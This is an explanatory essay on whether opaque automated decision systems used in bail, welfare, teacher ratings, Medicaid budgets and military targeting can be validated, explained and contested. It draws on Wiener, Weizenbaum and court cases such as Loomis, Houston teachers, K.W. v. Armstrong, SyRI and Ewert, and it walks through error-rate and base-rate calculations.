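# Opaque AI decisions in law, civil rights and war: can they be validated, explained and contested?

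## The claim and the decisions it concerns

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. Courts use these systems when deciding whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Welfare agencies use them to grant, cut or stop payments, employers and lenders use them to sort applicants, and armed forces use them to select targets. Some systems act on their own, while decision-support systems rank, score or recommend and leave the formal decision to a human. In both cases, the affected person, meaning the person the decision concerns, often cannot find out how or why the system produced its output. This is usually called opacity. It is relative to a person, so a system may be opaque to a defendant but not to the engineer who built it.

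A common claim holds that humans can neither validate nor understand such decisions, and that the systems should therefore not touch anyone's welfare. Written out as an argument, it has two premises about what humans can do and one about what is permissible:

1. Humans cannot validate these decisions. (Validation is evidence that a system does its job well enough, on the people and in the setting where someone uses it.)
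2. Humans cannot understand these decisions.
3. What humans cannot validate or understand must not decide people's welfare.

The conclusion follows, but the short form of the claim doesn't settle how to read the "or" in the last line. On a strict reading, one failing is enough to rule a system out, so a bail score with an excellent record but no intelligible reasons would be ruled out. On a lenient reading, only a system that fails on both counts is ruled out, so showing a good record fully answers the argument.

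The validation premise does not follow from the understanding premise either, because a model can be tested without anyone understanding how it works. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) describe how developers normally establish that a model is reliable. They run it on known cases that they kept out of training and count the errors. If the test set is large enough and the people in it resemble those the model will be used on, the error rate in the test is a good estimate of the error rate in use. Both conditions can fail, and Huang and Grote add that many machine learning models have done very well in training and badly in use, because the population had changed or because the model relied on a confounding detail. Still, someone who asserts that a system cannot be validated needs a reason beyond its opacity, such as a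 lack of suitable test cases.

A track record describes only the model as a whole. A score that is right nine times in ten is wrong about one person in ten, and the record does not show which one. Huang and Grote therefore distinguish justifying a model, which concerns its use on everybody, from contesting a decision, which means showing that one decision already made was wrong and should be reversed. Understanding matters most for contestation, because the affected person has to find the error.

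The remaining premise is moral, and no experiment will settle it. Huang and Grote report that some critics think such demands hold algorithms to a higher standard than the institutions they replace.

### What "cannot" means

People who say that a decision cannot be validated or understood may mean any of three importantly different things.

- **In principle:** no method, now or later, could do it.
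- **With present methods:** nobody yet has a method that works on this system, or none that works before the decision takes effect.
- **For want of access:** a method exists, but a vendor, an agency or an army withholds the code, the data or the test results from those who would apply it.

A defence lawyer who says "nobody can check this score" about a ten-line formula that a company keeps secret is complaining about a lack of access, which a court order or a clause in a purchasing contract can fix. A researcher who says the same about a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, all of them open to inspection, means that we lack the methods to check it. That is a reason to wait, or to choose a simpler system in the meantime. Opacity alone would support a permanent ban only if checking were impossible in principle, and evidence of secrecy, however plentiful, doesn't show that it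 is.

### Four decisions

The first example is a bail hearing, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant who has not been convicted. The judge receives a score estimating how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before trial. A high score can lead to weeks or months in jail, during which the defendant may lose a job or a home. If the score is mistakenly low, the defendant may be released and harm someone.

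A welfare agency's system checks a claim against the scheme's rules and other records, such as tax returns, and can then refuse the claim, reduce the payment or flag the file for a fraud investigation. The decision affects the claimant and everyone who lives on the same money. Errors are in theory reversible, but a claimant who receives a back payment a year later may already have been evicted.

Huang and Grote give an example from hiring, in which a model filters applicants by their CVs before the interview stage. A rejected applicant may never learn that a model was involved, and so may not know there is anything to dispute.

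A targeting system combines material such as aerial images, intercepted communications and location records, and proposes a building or a person for attack. An officer approves or rejects the proposal. The people affected are the person named and anyone nearby, and they normally learn of the decision when the weapon hits. An appeal can free a jailed defendant but can't undo a death, so a check can protect these people only if it comes before the strike.

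### Input, score, threshold, decision

These systems involve several separate steps, and much of the argument about them goes wrong because people refer to all the steps as "the algorithm". An invented bail formula illustrates the steps. It gives two points for each missed court date in the past two years, up to four points, one point for another pending charge, and one point if the defendant is under 23. Scores therefore run from 0 to 6, and the court labels anyone with 4 or more "high risk".

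A 22-year-old man gets 2 points for his age, 1 for a pending charge and 1 for a missed court date, for a total of 4. The label appears on the judge's screen, and the judge detains him.

The *inputs* are the facts that go into the formula. If the missed court date belongs to another man with the same name, the correct score is 2. Finding this error is part of verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification or that a single output matches the facts. This requires checking the court register but not understanding how the formula works, though he does need to know that it uses missed court dates.

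The *score* depends on the weights. Two points for a missed court date may be too many if most people who miss one forgot it and would come after a reminder. Checking this requires data on many defendants, not just one person's file.

The *threshold* is the score at which consequences begin. If the court had set it at 5 instead of 4, the same man with the same score would not have received the label. Whoever chose 4 weighed jailing people who would have returned to court against releasing people who would not. Better statistics can inform that policy choice, but people still have to make it.

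The *decision* is what happens to the man. For this claim, a decision is automated if it has a legal or similarly serious effect and a system makes it or in practice determines it. If a judge in practice detains everyone with the label, the system determines the outcome, and the detention is an automated decision even though the judge formally makes it. A judge who reads the file and sometimes releases people despite the label is using the system as decision support.

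### Formulas, trained models and language models

The invented bail score belongs to the oldest kind of system, in which people write the rules or formula and the computer applies them. Some of these systems encode a law, such as a program that calculates a housing payment from income and household size. The main check for them is verification, which tests whether the code matches the statute. Others, like the bail score, make a prediction and need validation as well, however simple they look. Fixed rules can also be very hard to follow once there are thousands of them and several generations of programmers have amended them.

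A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights in a model trained to predict an outcome. Developers collect past cases in which the outcome is known, such as 50,000 defendants with court records of whether each came back, and the procedure adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The resulting model may be short enough to print on a card, or it may be a neural network with millions of weights, none of which corresponds to a reason that a person could give. The outcome must be something that was recorded, and it is often a stand-in for what the user wants to know. Huang and Grote cite the use of health costs as a measure of health needs, although the two can differ.

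Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to predict the next fragment of a word in enormous amounts of text, and then train them further to follow instructions. An agency can give such a model a claimant's whole file and ask for a summary, a recommendation or a draft refusal letter. The model has no short list of inputs, so anything in the file may affect the result, including the claimant's spelling. It also has no score or threshold unless somebody asks for one. The same file can give different results on two runs, or when the request is reworded without changing its meaning. A language model will also give reasons when asked, but these are more generated text, and whether they match what led to the recommendation has to be tested separately.

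The understanding premise means different things for different kinds of system. Anyone who has the ten-line formula can work through it by hand, so there the premise can only be a complaint about lack of access. With a large neural network, such as a language model, a reader with full access to the weights still can't say why it produced a particular output, so the complaint is about the limits of present methods. Real systems mix these kinds. For example, a language model may extract facts from a file and pass them to a fixed formula, and any mistakes in those facts then affect the formula's result.

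### Wiener and Weizenbaum

The worry predates the systems now in use. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued against the assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and must therefore stay under their control. His evidence was machines that played board games. The simplest gave fixed numerical weights to factors such as the value and mobility of pieces and chose the move with the highest total. Newer machines stopped from time to time to calculate, from the record of past games, which weighting correlated best with winning, and then played on with the new weights. At checkers, such a machine could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of work and training.

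Wiener granted that people may well be able, in principle, to understand whatever they build sooner or later. But a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism after that point is useless. He compared the operator's position to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles are sound but the patient falls because no information comes back about where the limbs are. An off switch is little help to an operator who cannot tell when to use it. In the terms above, this is a claim that present methods may not provide understanding in time. The checkers example supports it only partly, since a programmer who loses to the machine can still print out its weights.

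The deadline is tightest in war, where Wiener expected learning machines to take over pushing the nuclear button. He thought such a machine would also be hard to validate, because nobody could train it on real nuclear wars; enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity first. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while losing everything else the country cared about. The problem is milder in slower settings. Wiener's bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, fills up with unsaleable bottles before the owner finds out that he should have stopped six months earlier. Similarly, a benefits system can refuse thousands of claims before the first appeal reaches a judge.

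Twelve years later the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, quoted Wiener's passage and declared that the situation had arrived. He attributed it mainly to the size of programs rather than their speed. His examples included the target selection systems used in Vietnam and the war games used in the Pentagon. Teams of programmers had patched these very large programs together over years until they worked. By the time such a program came into use, most of its makers had moved on, and no person or small team understood it. Weizenbaum concluded that decisions now followed rules that no one knew explicitly, and that no one dared to change the rules because any substantial change was likely to break the program. He wrote, "No human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says,'" and he thought there was no longer any basis for challenging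 it.

These were fixed-rule systems, so Weizenbaum's complaint does not depend on machine learning. He exempted programs that rest on an explicit theory, such as Mathlab, which did applied mathematics. Programming errors aside, a user who rejects one of Mathlab's results is disagreeing with a piece of mathematics and can argue the point. Weizenbaum gave little evidence about the military systems. He named no particular system and described no mistaken strike. The one malfunction he documented was a programming error that destroyed 117 weather balloons in September 1971, and he blamed censorship for the lack of public knowledge about similar accidents with weapons.

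His student Ronni Rosenberg (1980) made the idea more exact in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*. She argued that incomprehensibility depends on who is looking at a system and by what criteria, and is not a property of the system itself. An airline reservation system can be clear to the clerks who use it every day and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. She also noticed that users of incomprehensible systems must either redo the computer's work themselves or accept its output uncritically.

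By then Weizenbaum had given the subject a chapter, "Incomprehensible Programs", in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). A lecture slide, the University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do*, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the decisions he wanted to keep from computers. It illustrates the reason with a later machine, the chess computer Deep Blue, since one may know how Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move against Kasparov. The book also makes a second argument, which is easy to confuse with the one about comprehension. In the preface, which the magazine Computers and People (1976) reprinted, Weizenbaum held that computers ought not to do some tasks, whether or not they can. No validation study or explanation could answer that objection, because it applies even to a system that has been fully validated and explained.

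In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976) summed up the book by this second argument, that it is immoral to give computers tasks that only humans ought to do. Unlike the moral argument, the argument from incomprehensibility can be answered, because a program that can show its reasoning gives its users something to check and dispute. Weizenbaum's article had allowed for this when it exempted Mathlab and Dendral, a chemistry program that Buchanan had helped to build, because users could evaluate the programs' knowledge against explicit theory. A model whose weights come from training has no such theory to show its users.

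## Why a decision is opaque: secrecy, lack of expertise or complexity

The lack of a theory behind a trained model is only one reason why a decision can be opaque. In the best-known court cases, someone who knew how the decision was made refused to explain it, or nobody had kept proper records.

How opaque a decision is depends on the question as well as on who is asking. A defendant with a risk score may ask which facts went into it, how much each one counted, whether the total is right, and why arrests count at all. He may be able to find the facts in his report but have no way to answer the other questions.

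### Sources of opacity and kinds of knowledge

In *How the machine ‘thinks’*, Burrell (2016) traced opacity to three sources. A company or state may deliberately keep a system secret. Even if the program is published, nearly everyone it affects may lack the technical training to read it. And the scale and workings of a learned model may prevent even an expert with full access from understanding it. A court order can address secrecy and a hired expert can make up for missing training, but neither does much about complexity.

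Creel (2021), in *Opening the Black Box*, distinguishes three things one can know about a computation: the algorithm, which is the rule the system follows as a whole; the code, which is how programmers wrote that rule down; and the run, which is what happened when a particular machine processed particular data. In the invented bail formula, again, the rule may give two points for a missed court date while a typing error in the code gives three. Or the rule and code may both be right, but the run still goes wrong because the court register was out of date that morning. Someone disputing a single decision usually needs to know about the run, which a published description of the algorithm does not cover.

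### Secret weights: Loomis and Houston

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included three scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. All three were high. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and sentenced him to eleven years, six of them in confinement.

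Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the weights as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see them. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that this secrecy did not violate his right to due process. Loomis had the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 previous arrests, and he could have corrected any that were wrong. He could also have argued that other facts showed the scores were too high.

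That answers the question about inputs but not the one about weights. Loomis could not find out, for instance, how the tool used his sex. He thought it treated being male as a risk factor, while the State said it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. Because of the secrecy, the court couldn't tell who was right.

The justices did attach conditions to the use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or let them settle whether an offender can safely live under supervision. A judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report containing the scores must also carry written warnings, including that the weights are secret and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. Loomis's sentence stood, in large part because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.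 Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in her concurrence that the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, then repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2017, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records.

Disclosure would have settled the argument about sex and let an expert recompute the scores, but it would not have supplied the missing Wisconsin study. A simple, public formula might also have done the same job as COMPAS. Abrahamson cited research in which a model using four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) did just as well, though this doesn't tell us how accurate COMPAS is or what is inside it.

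Teachers in Houston fared better a year later. From 2011 to 2015 their school district rated them with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the company SAS, which estimates how far a teacher's pupils improved on standardized tests compared with the state average. Dividing this estimate by its standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) gave a score that placed each teacher in one of five categories, and a score below −2 meant the lowest category. The district said it aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

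In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), the evidence showed that SAS withheld its code from both the district and the teachers, and that the district never audited the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. The scores also depended on one another, so a teacher who wanted to check her own needed the data behind all of them. The district had told teachers that it could not correct one score alone, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's result.

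The judge relied on an older case about two air traffic controllers, whose employer dismissed them over drug tests after their urine samples were no longer available. In that case, a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for a chance to retest the samples. The judge held that Houston's teachers likewise had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct, and he let their procedural claim proceed. He rejected their claim that the scores were irrational, because the constitution allows governments to use blunt tools and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. Education Week (2017) reported the settlement that October.

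Even if the source code had been published, a teacher would also have needed the test records of other teachers' pupils, working software and a statistician. Secrecy was the deciding issue in the case, but the calculation also had many layers, and few teachers could have followed it without help.

### A simple formula and bad records: Idaho

Idaho sets a yearly spending limit for each adult with a developmental disability who receives care outside an institution through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. In July 2011 it changed the weights in its budget formula, and many limits fell. The notices gave the new amount but no reason for it, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage. The claimants' complaint, published by the ACLU of Idaho (2019), alleged cuts of up to 42%. The State first called the formula a trade secret but had to reveal it early in the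 litigation.

*K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, describes a spreadsheet that starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts a dollar amount for each recorded characteristic or need. One plaintiff, K.C., started at $24,476.75. Her age took off $3,190.68 and her living situation added $8,881.87, which makes $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but the spreadsheet doesn't show why her age reduced the total by that amount. To find out, the plaintiffs needed the records from which the State had derived the amounts.

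Those records were in poor shape. The State began with 3,512 participant records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. It lost more to unmatched identity numbers and missing payments. One record showed a budget of $24 million. The software could use 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. (The court put the loss at 66%, which fits its own counts only if one leaves out the first 1,300.) Officials knew they should recalibrate the formula every year but had not done so. They had never checked how many people received too little, though their own estimates ran from 10% to 15%. Before the State abolished human reconsideration of the formula's figures, 62% of budgets went up after review.

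The court held that a tool this unreliable deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, and ordered the State to prepare a plan with the claimants' lawyers for improving and testing it. Nobody would have found these faults without disclosure, but disclosure did not repair them. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), the State had agreed to finish a new budget system by 2020 but still had not done so in 2024.

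The case also shows that whether a decision is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. The formula was easy for the participants' lawyers to follow but opaque to the participants, whose care depended on it. A coordinator who helped participants testified that most of her clients could not read the budget notice and that almost none could fill in a request for a hearing.

### Systems adopted without explanation: Arkansas and SyRI

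For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to set how many hours of home care a severely disabled person received, commonly up to 56 a week, according to Midpage. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced that judgment with a formula that sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. The claimants said their hours fell by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. They also said the department's public notice had not mentioned the new method. If so, the department had left people unaware that there was a formula to ask about.

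A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the department had not adequately notified people of changes in how it determined their hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas (2016), whose lawyers brought the later state case. In that case, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the formula in 2017. The trial judge then barred the formula in May 2018 because the department had not given proper public notice, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The department responded with an emergency rule to bring the formula back without notice. The judge found the department in contempt, but the Arkansas Supreme Court later overturned that finding.

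Timely disclosure would have fixed this legal defect, because the rulings concerned procedure, but it would not have restored any hours of care. The old arrangement was not transparent either, since a nurse's discretion leaves no formula to check. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the federal Medicaid agency refused to let Arkansas return to it because the agency would not approve a subjective method. A written formula can be easier to check than a nurse's discretion, provided that people are allowed to read it.

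SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a Dutch system that combined government data to predict who might be committing tax or benefits fraud. The government refused in court to give meaningful information about how it made these predictions, and Human Rights Watch (2020) noted that people under suspicion could therefore hardly challenge an investigation. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court ruled that the law behind the system violated Article 8 of the convention, which protects private life. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, a Dutch privacy group.

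The Next Web's *Court orders moratorium on black box AI that detects welfare fraud* (2020) describes the system as black box AI. That description may have been right, but outsiders can't tell a list of five rules from a neural network if the state discloses neither. Publishing the model would have met only part of the court's objection, which also concerned how much personal data the government gathered and for what purposes. The court did not hold that every system of this kind is unlawful.

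These cases are good evidence that secrecy and poor record-keeping were what kept people from understanding the decisions. In all five, somebody withheld or failed to announce something that existed, and no court considered a model that its own makers had shown they could not explain. The cases are much weaker evidence that the systems were simple. Idaho's certainly was, and Arkansas's tiers look simple, but Houston's calculation was not, and the workings of COMPAS and SyRI stayed secret. The sample is also biased towards secrecy, because a lawsuit is easier to bring when there is a document to demand. All five systems were in use before 2020, so they provide little evidence about agencies that now put files through a language model.

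### When every weight is public

Some developers publish the weights of large neural networks. The weights are then no longer secret, and a trained reader can repeat every step of the calculation. In a common design, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, replaces a negative total with zero and passes the result on. Many such units form each layer, and the layers run one after another. A language model with seven billion weights does roughly seven billion multiplications for each fragment of a word. A person doing one multiplication per second would need about 220 years to finish them.

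A computer can print out a network's whole calculation, so speed isn't the main difficulty, but the printout would be a very long list of correct sums. In Idaho's spreadsheet, the figure of $3,190.68 belonged to a field labelled "age", so a claimant could object to it. A weight in a network has no such label and usually plays a part in handling very different inputs, so a rejected applicant can't pick out a line to object to. In Creel's terms, the code and the run are open, but the algorithm, meaning a rule that a human could state, is missing. *Seeing without knowing*, an article on the limits of transparency, disputes the assumption that whoever can see a system knows how it works and can govern it.

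Public weights are still useful because they let anyone change one fact in a file and rerun the model to see whether the output changes, or test it on thousands of cases, without a vendor's permission.

### The case for secrecy

Vendors' main argument for secrecy is that few companies would pay to develop a formula that competitors could copy. Houston's school district argued that due process did not entitle teachers to put the vendor, SAS, out of business. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas replied that protecting trade secrets did not justify violating employees' rights. If a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the agency must drop its policy, and the vendor may keep its secret. That seems right, though it is a loss for anyone who thinks the scores were useful. After the settlement, the American Federation of Teachers said that Houston had no contractor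 willing or able to meet the court's standard, which in practice ended the use of such scores to dismiss teachers.

Courts in Idaho found less drastic remedies. Assessors there calculated part of each person's score in a booklet of about 20 pages and copied the totals by hand onto worksheets. A few points could change a person's budget by thousands of dollars. The State let participants look at particular questions but banned the booklet from appeal hearings. The booklet's publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, warned of substantial economic loss if people copied it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho found that the risk of error outweighed this harm, and that the State could greatly reduce the harm by releasing only the pages needed for an appeal, under a protective order.

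The same dispute arose again in 2023 over a different questionnaire, whose publisher did not allow Medicaid recipients to see the manual. The U.S. District Court noted the claimants' point that the publisher was selling the manual on its public website. The ACLU of Idaho quotes the judge as writing that a complete ban "defies logic". According to *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (Lutz, 2023), the State had to share the information or find another vendor. In the European Union, the Court of Justice has left it to the authority or court handling the case to balance trade secrets against explanation.

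The other argument is that people will game a system once they know how it works, which Houghton Mifflin Harcourt called "teaching to the test". This argument is stronger when people can alter the inputs. Loomis could not have reduced his 12 past arrests by learning how much each one counted. A relative who knows which answers raise a care budget could exaggerate at the next yearly assessment, although an assessor also examines medical records.

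The case for secrecy is strongest in fraud detection, because people who know what triggers an investigation can change their behaviour to avoid one. Even there, judges in The Hague were not persuaded that the state had to hide its risk model. A government could show the model to a judge, or to an expert bound to confidentiality, without publishing it. Disclosure is also sometimes harmless because people can avoid being flagged by following the rules, as when claimants start declaring income because they learn that the system flags those who leave it off the form.

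## What it takes to validate a system that scores people

A government that keeps its fraud model secret can still show how often the model is right, because validation needs only the model's outputs and a record of what later turned out to be true.

The tester starts by naming the target, the outcome the score should predict. "Dangerous" is too vague, but "arrested again within two years of release" is specific enough because two clerks with the same police records would agree on whether it happened. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) takes the concept of validity from the social sciences and turns it into questions for people planning such a tool, including whether the predictive task is legitimate.

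The tester then runs the model on cases not used in its training and measures two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of people without the property sought whom the model flags. The miss rate is the share of people with the property whom it doesn't flag. If the model gives probabilities, the tester also checks its calibration, meaning whether the probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 people a 30% chance of arrest, the police later arrest about 30 of them.

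A model that gives everyone the average risk is perfectly calibrated but can't tell high-risk people from low-risk ones. Testers therefore also measure how well a model ranks people, usually with the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended got a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counted as half. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

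These results hold for the place and period the test cases came from, so the tester has to repeat the measurements where the agency will use the model, and keep repeating them while it is in use. In 2017 Epic, an American healthcare technology company, released a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version, according to *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023).

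### A fraud model that is usually wrong when it flags someone

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims, of which 2% are fraudulent (the base rate). Its model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the legitimate ones (the false positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

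The model flags 6,500 people, of whom 1,600, or 24.6%, committed fraud. About three out of four flagged people are honest, even though the model flags only one honest claimant in twenty, because honest claimants far outnumber fraudulent ones. Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before the model runs, the odds that a claim is fraudulent are 2 to 98. A fraudulent claim is 16 times as likely to trigger a flag as an honest one (80% divided by 5%), so a flag raises the odds to 32 to 98, which is a probability of 32/130, or 24.6%.

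This model could be useful to an agency with enough staff to check 6,500 files. Checking the flagged files would find 1,600 frauds, while checking the same number at random would find about 130. But if the agency stopped payments to everyone the model flagged, it would cut off 4,900 honest people. The error rates are the same in both cases, so whether the model is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, because the model classifies 94.7% of claims correctly, while one that never flagged anyone would classify 98% correctly.

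The table is much less informative about one flagged claimant. The 24.6% is the share of the whole flagged group that committed fraud, and it may not be the best estimate of the chance that she did. Suppose that 500 of the flagged people are seasonal workers, flagged because their pay is irregular, and that only five of them committed fraud. For a flagged claimant known to be a seasonal worker, the figure is then 1%. An investigator who opens her file will usually learn something similarly relevant, which is a good reason to open it before doing anything else.

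Individual scores can also be unstable. Wang and colleagues cite research in which models that predict missed court dates could put defendants with the same true risk into very different risk groups. Equally accurate models may disagree about the same person. An overall error rate may also hide much higher rates for some groups.

### COMPAS against people on the internet

Judging a tool's accuracy requires a baseline. COMPAS, the tool in Eric Loomis's sentencing report, draws on 137 questions. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared it with 400 people recruited online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, with details such as age, sex, current charge and number of past offences, and guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were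 right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. IEEE Spectrum reported that pooling the participants' answers raised their accuracy to 67%. A simple formula that used only age and number of previous convictions also reached 67%, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

Gizmodo reported that the company behind COMPAS said the study confirmed its tool's validity because COMPAS matched an increasingly accepted AUC standard of 0.70. The tool may be valid by that standard, but an AUC of 0.70 means that when a person who reoffended is paired at random with one who did not, the one who did not gets the higher score about three times in ten.

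The experiment's participants had an easier task than a judge has in court, because they saw only a handful of relevant facts and learned after each guess whether it was correct. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with and without this feedback, and added the harder task of predicting arrests for violent crime, which are much rarer. The table compares their results with the accuracy of predicting that nobody is rearrested, which follows from the base rate.

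| Share of correct predictions | Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting that nobody is rearrested | 52% | 89% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Lay people with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Lay people without feedback | 62% | 60% |

COMPAS was clearly more accurate than the lay people at predicting violent crime. They kept overestimating the risk even though the researchers repeatedly told them the base rate. But COMPAS's 89% accuracy was no better than assuming that no one would be arrested.

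Lin and colleagues therefore looked at rankings too. Using data from a southwestern state, where 9% of people returned to prison, they gave participants fuller descriptions and no feedback. The half of the group that participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, hardly better than chance. The half rated riskiest by the LSI-R, another widely used checklist, contained 74%. This is decent evidence that statistical tools can outdo unaided guesses when files are detailed and people get no feedback, as in most courts. But neither experiment tested judges. The finding that a two-fact formula matches COMPAS still holds, since Lin and colleagues' own simple model did as well as COMPAS or slightly better on both tasks. On this evidence, the secret weights don't make defendants' scores more accurate.

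### Proxies and missing outcomes

All the Broward County figures use arrests as a proxy, or stand-in, for crimes, because nobody has a record of every crime. A person can commit a crime without being caught, and the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Wang and colleagues point out that accurate predictions of rearrest are therefore not necessarily accurate predictions of reoffending, and that the difference probably disadvantages Black defendants.

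Wang and colleagues give the example of ImpactPro, a system from the company Optum that helps decide which patients enter a programme for people at high risk. It should identify the patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicts healthcare costs. Someone with poor access to doctors may be very ill and still have low costs, so the model can predict their costs correctly and leave them out. More test cases won't reveal this problem if the testers also measure success by costs, so they need a separate measure of health.

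Sometimes the outcome is missing. A court finds out whether a defendant returns only if a judge releases him. The lender Upstart likewise sees defaults only among people it has lent to. Its records cannot show how many rejected applicants would have repaid, and a test that draws its cases from those records has the same gap.

The fraud example left out this problem. Filling in its table requires knowing whether each of the 100,000 claims was fraudulent, including the 93,500 that weren't flagged. A real agency knows this mostly for claims it has investigated. It can estimate the rest by investigating a random sample, though this bothers some honest claimants. A lender can approve a few applicants whom it would normally reject and write off the losses. The missing outcomes are hardest to learn where mistakes are most serious, since releasing defendants at random is much harder to defend.

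### Tools that meet new populations

The Public Safety Assessment, a tool used in American bail hearings, had an unusually large evidence base of 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Even so, in some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases. Wang and colleagues report that the tool's risk thresholds were severely miscalibrated there and that courts detained too many people as a result. In the fraud example, a similar drop in the base rate, from 2% to 0.2%, would reduce the share of correct flags from 24.6% to 3.1% if the error rates stayed the same. The model would flag 5,150 people, of whom 160 would be guilty.

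Canada's highest court has considered what an agency must do when it does not know whether a tool works on a particular group. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The prison service used five tools to assess him for psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, and the scores influenced its decisions on his security level, temporary absences and parole. Researchers had developed and tested the tools on mostly non-Indigenous people. The service had known since 2000 of the concern that they might not work on Indigenous prisoners. It had studied other tools and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners, but it had done no research on these five.

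Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools were probably biased to some degree, but he could not say whether the bias was tolerable or profound. An appeal court ruled against Ewert because this did not show that the tools were likely to give false results. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges disagreed. The law required the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate, and Ewert had to show only that it had not taken those steps, which he did. To keep using the tools, the prison service had to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners.

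The two dissenting judges read the same law as a duty to record test scores correctly, but not to research the tests. Ewert also lost his constitutional claims, because nobody had shown that the scores were unrelated to risk. The ruling therefore settles who has to find out whether the tools were wrong, without establishing that they were. It still gave Ewert more than Loomis got in Wisconsin, where the court responded to a similar lack of local evidence by requiring a printed warning. In the subtitle of *Cookie-Cutter Corrections*, his own chapter on the case, Ewert raises another complaint, the "fallacy of division", which is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is true of each member.

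A more recent Dutch case shows that errors can persist for years when nobody repeats the tests. Probation officers in the Netherlands use OxRec to help estimate whether a suspect or convict will reoffend. The government's Algorithm Register describes it in *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* as a scientifically based questionnaire. The probation service used it about 44,000 times a year. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the Dutch justice inspectorate, found in *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) that the software had mixed up the formulas for prisoners and suspects and used some wrong figures since its introduction in 2018. The inspectorate calculated that about a quarter of the recommendations misjudged the risk. Most of these errors were underestimates, particularly for drug users and people with serious mental illnesses.

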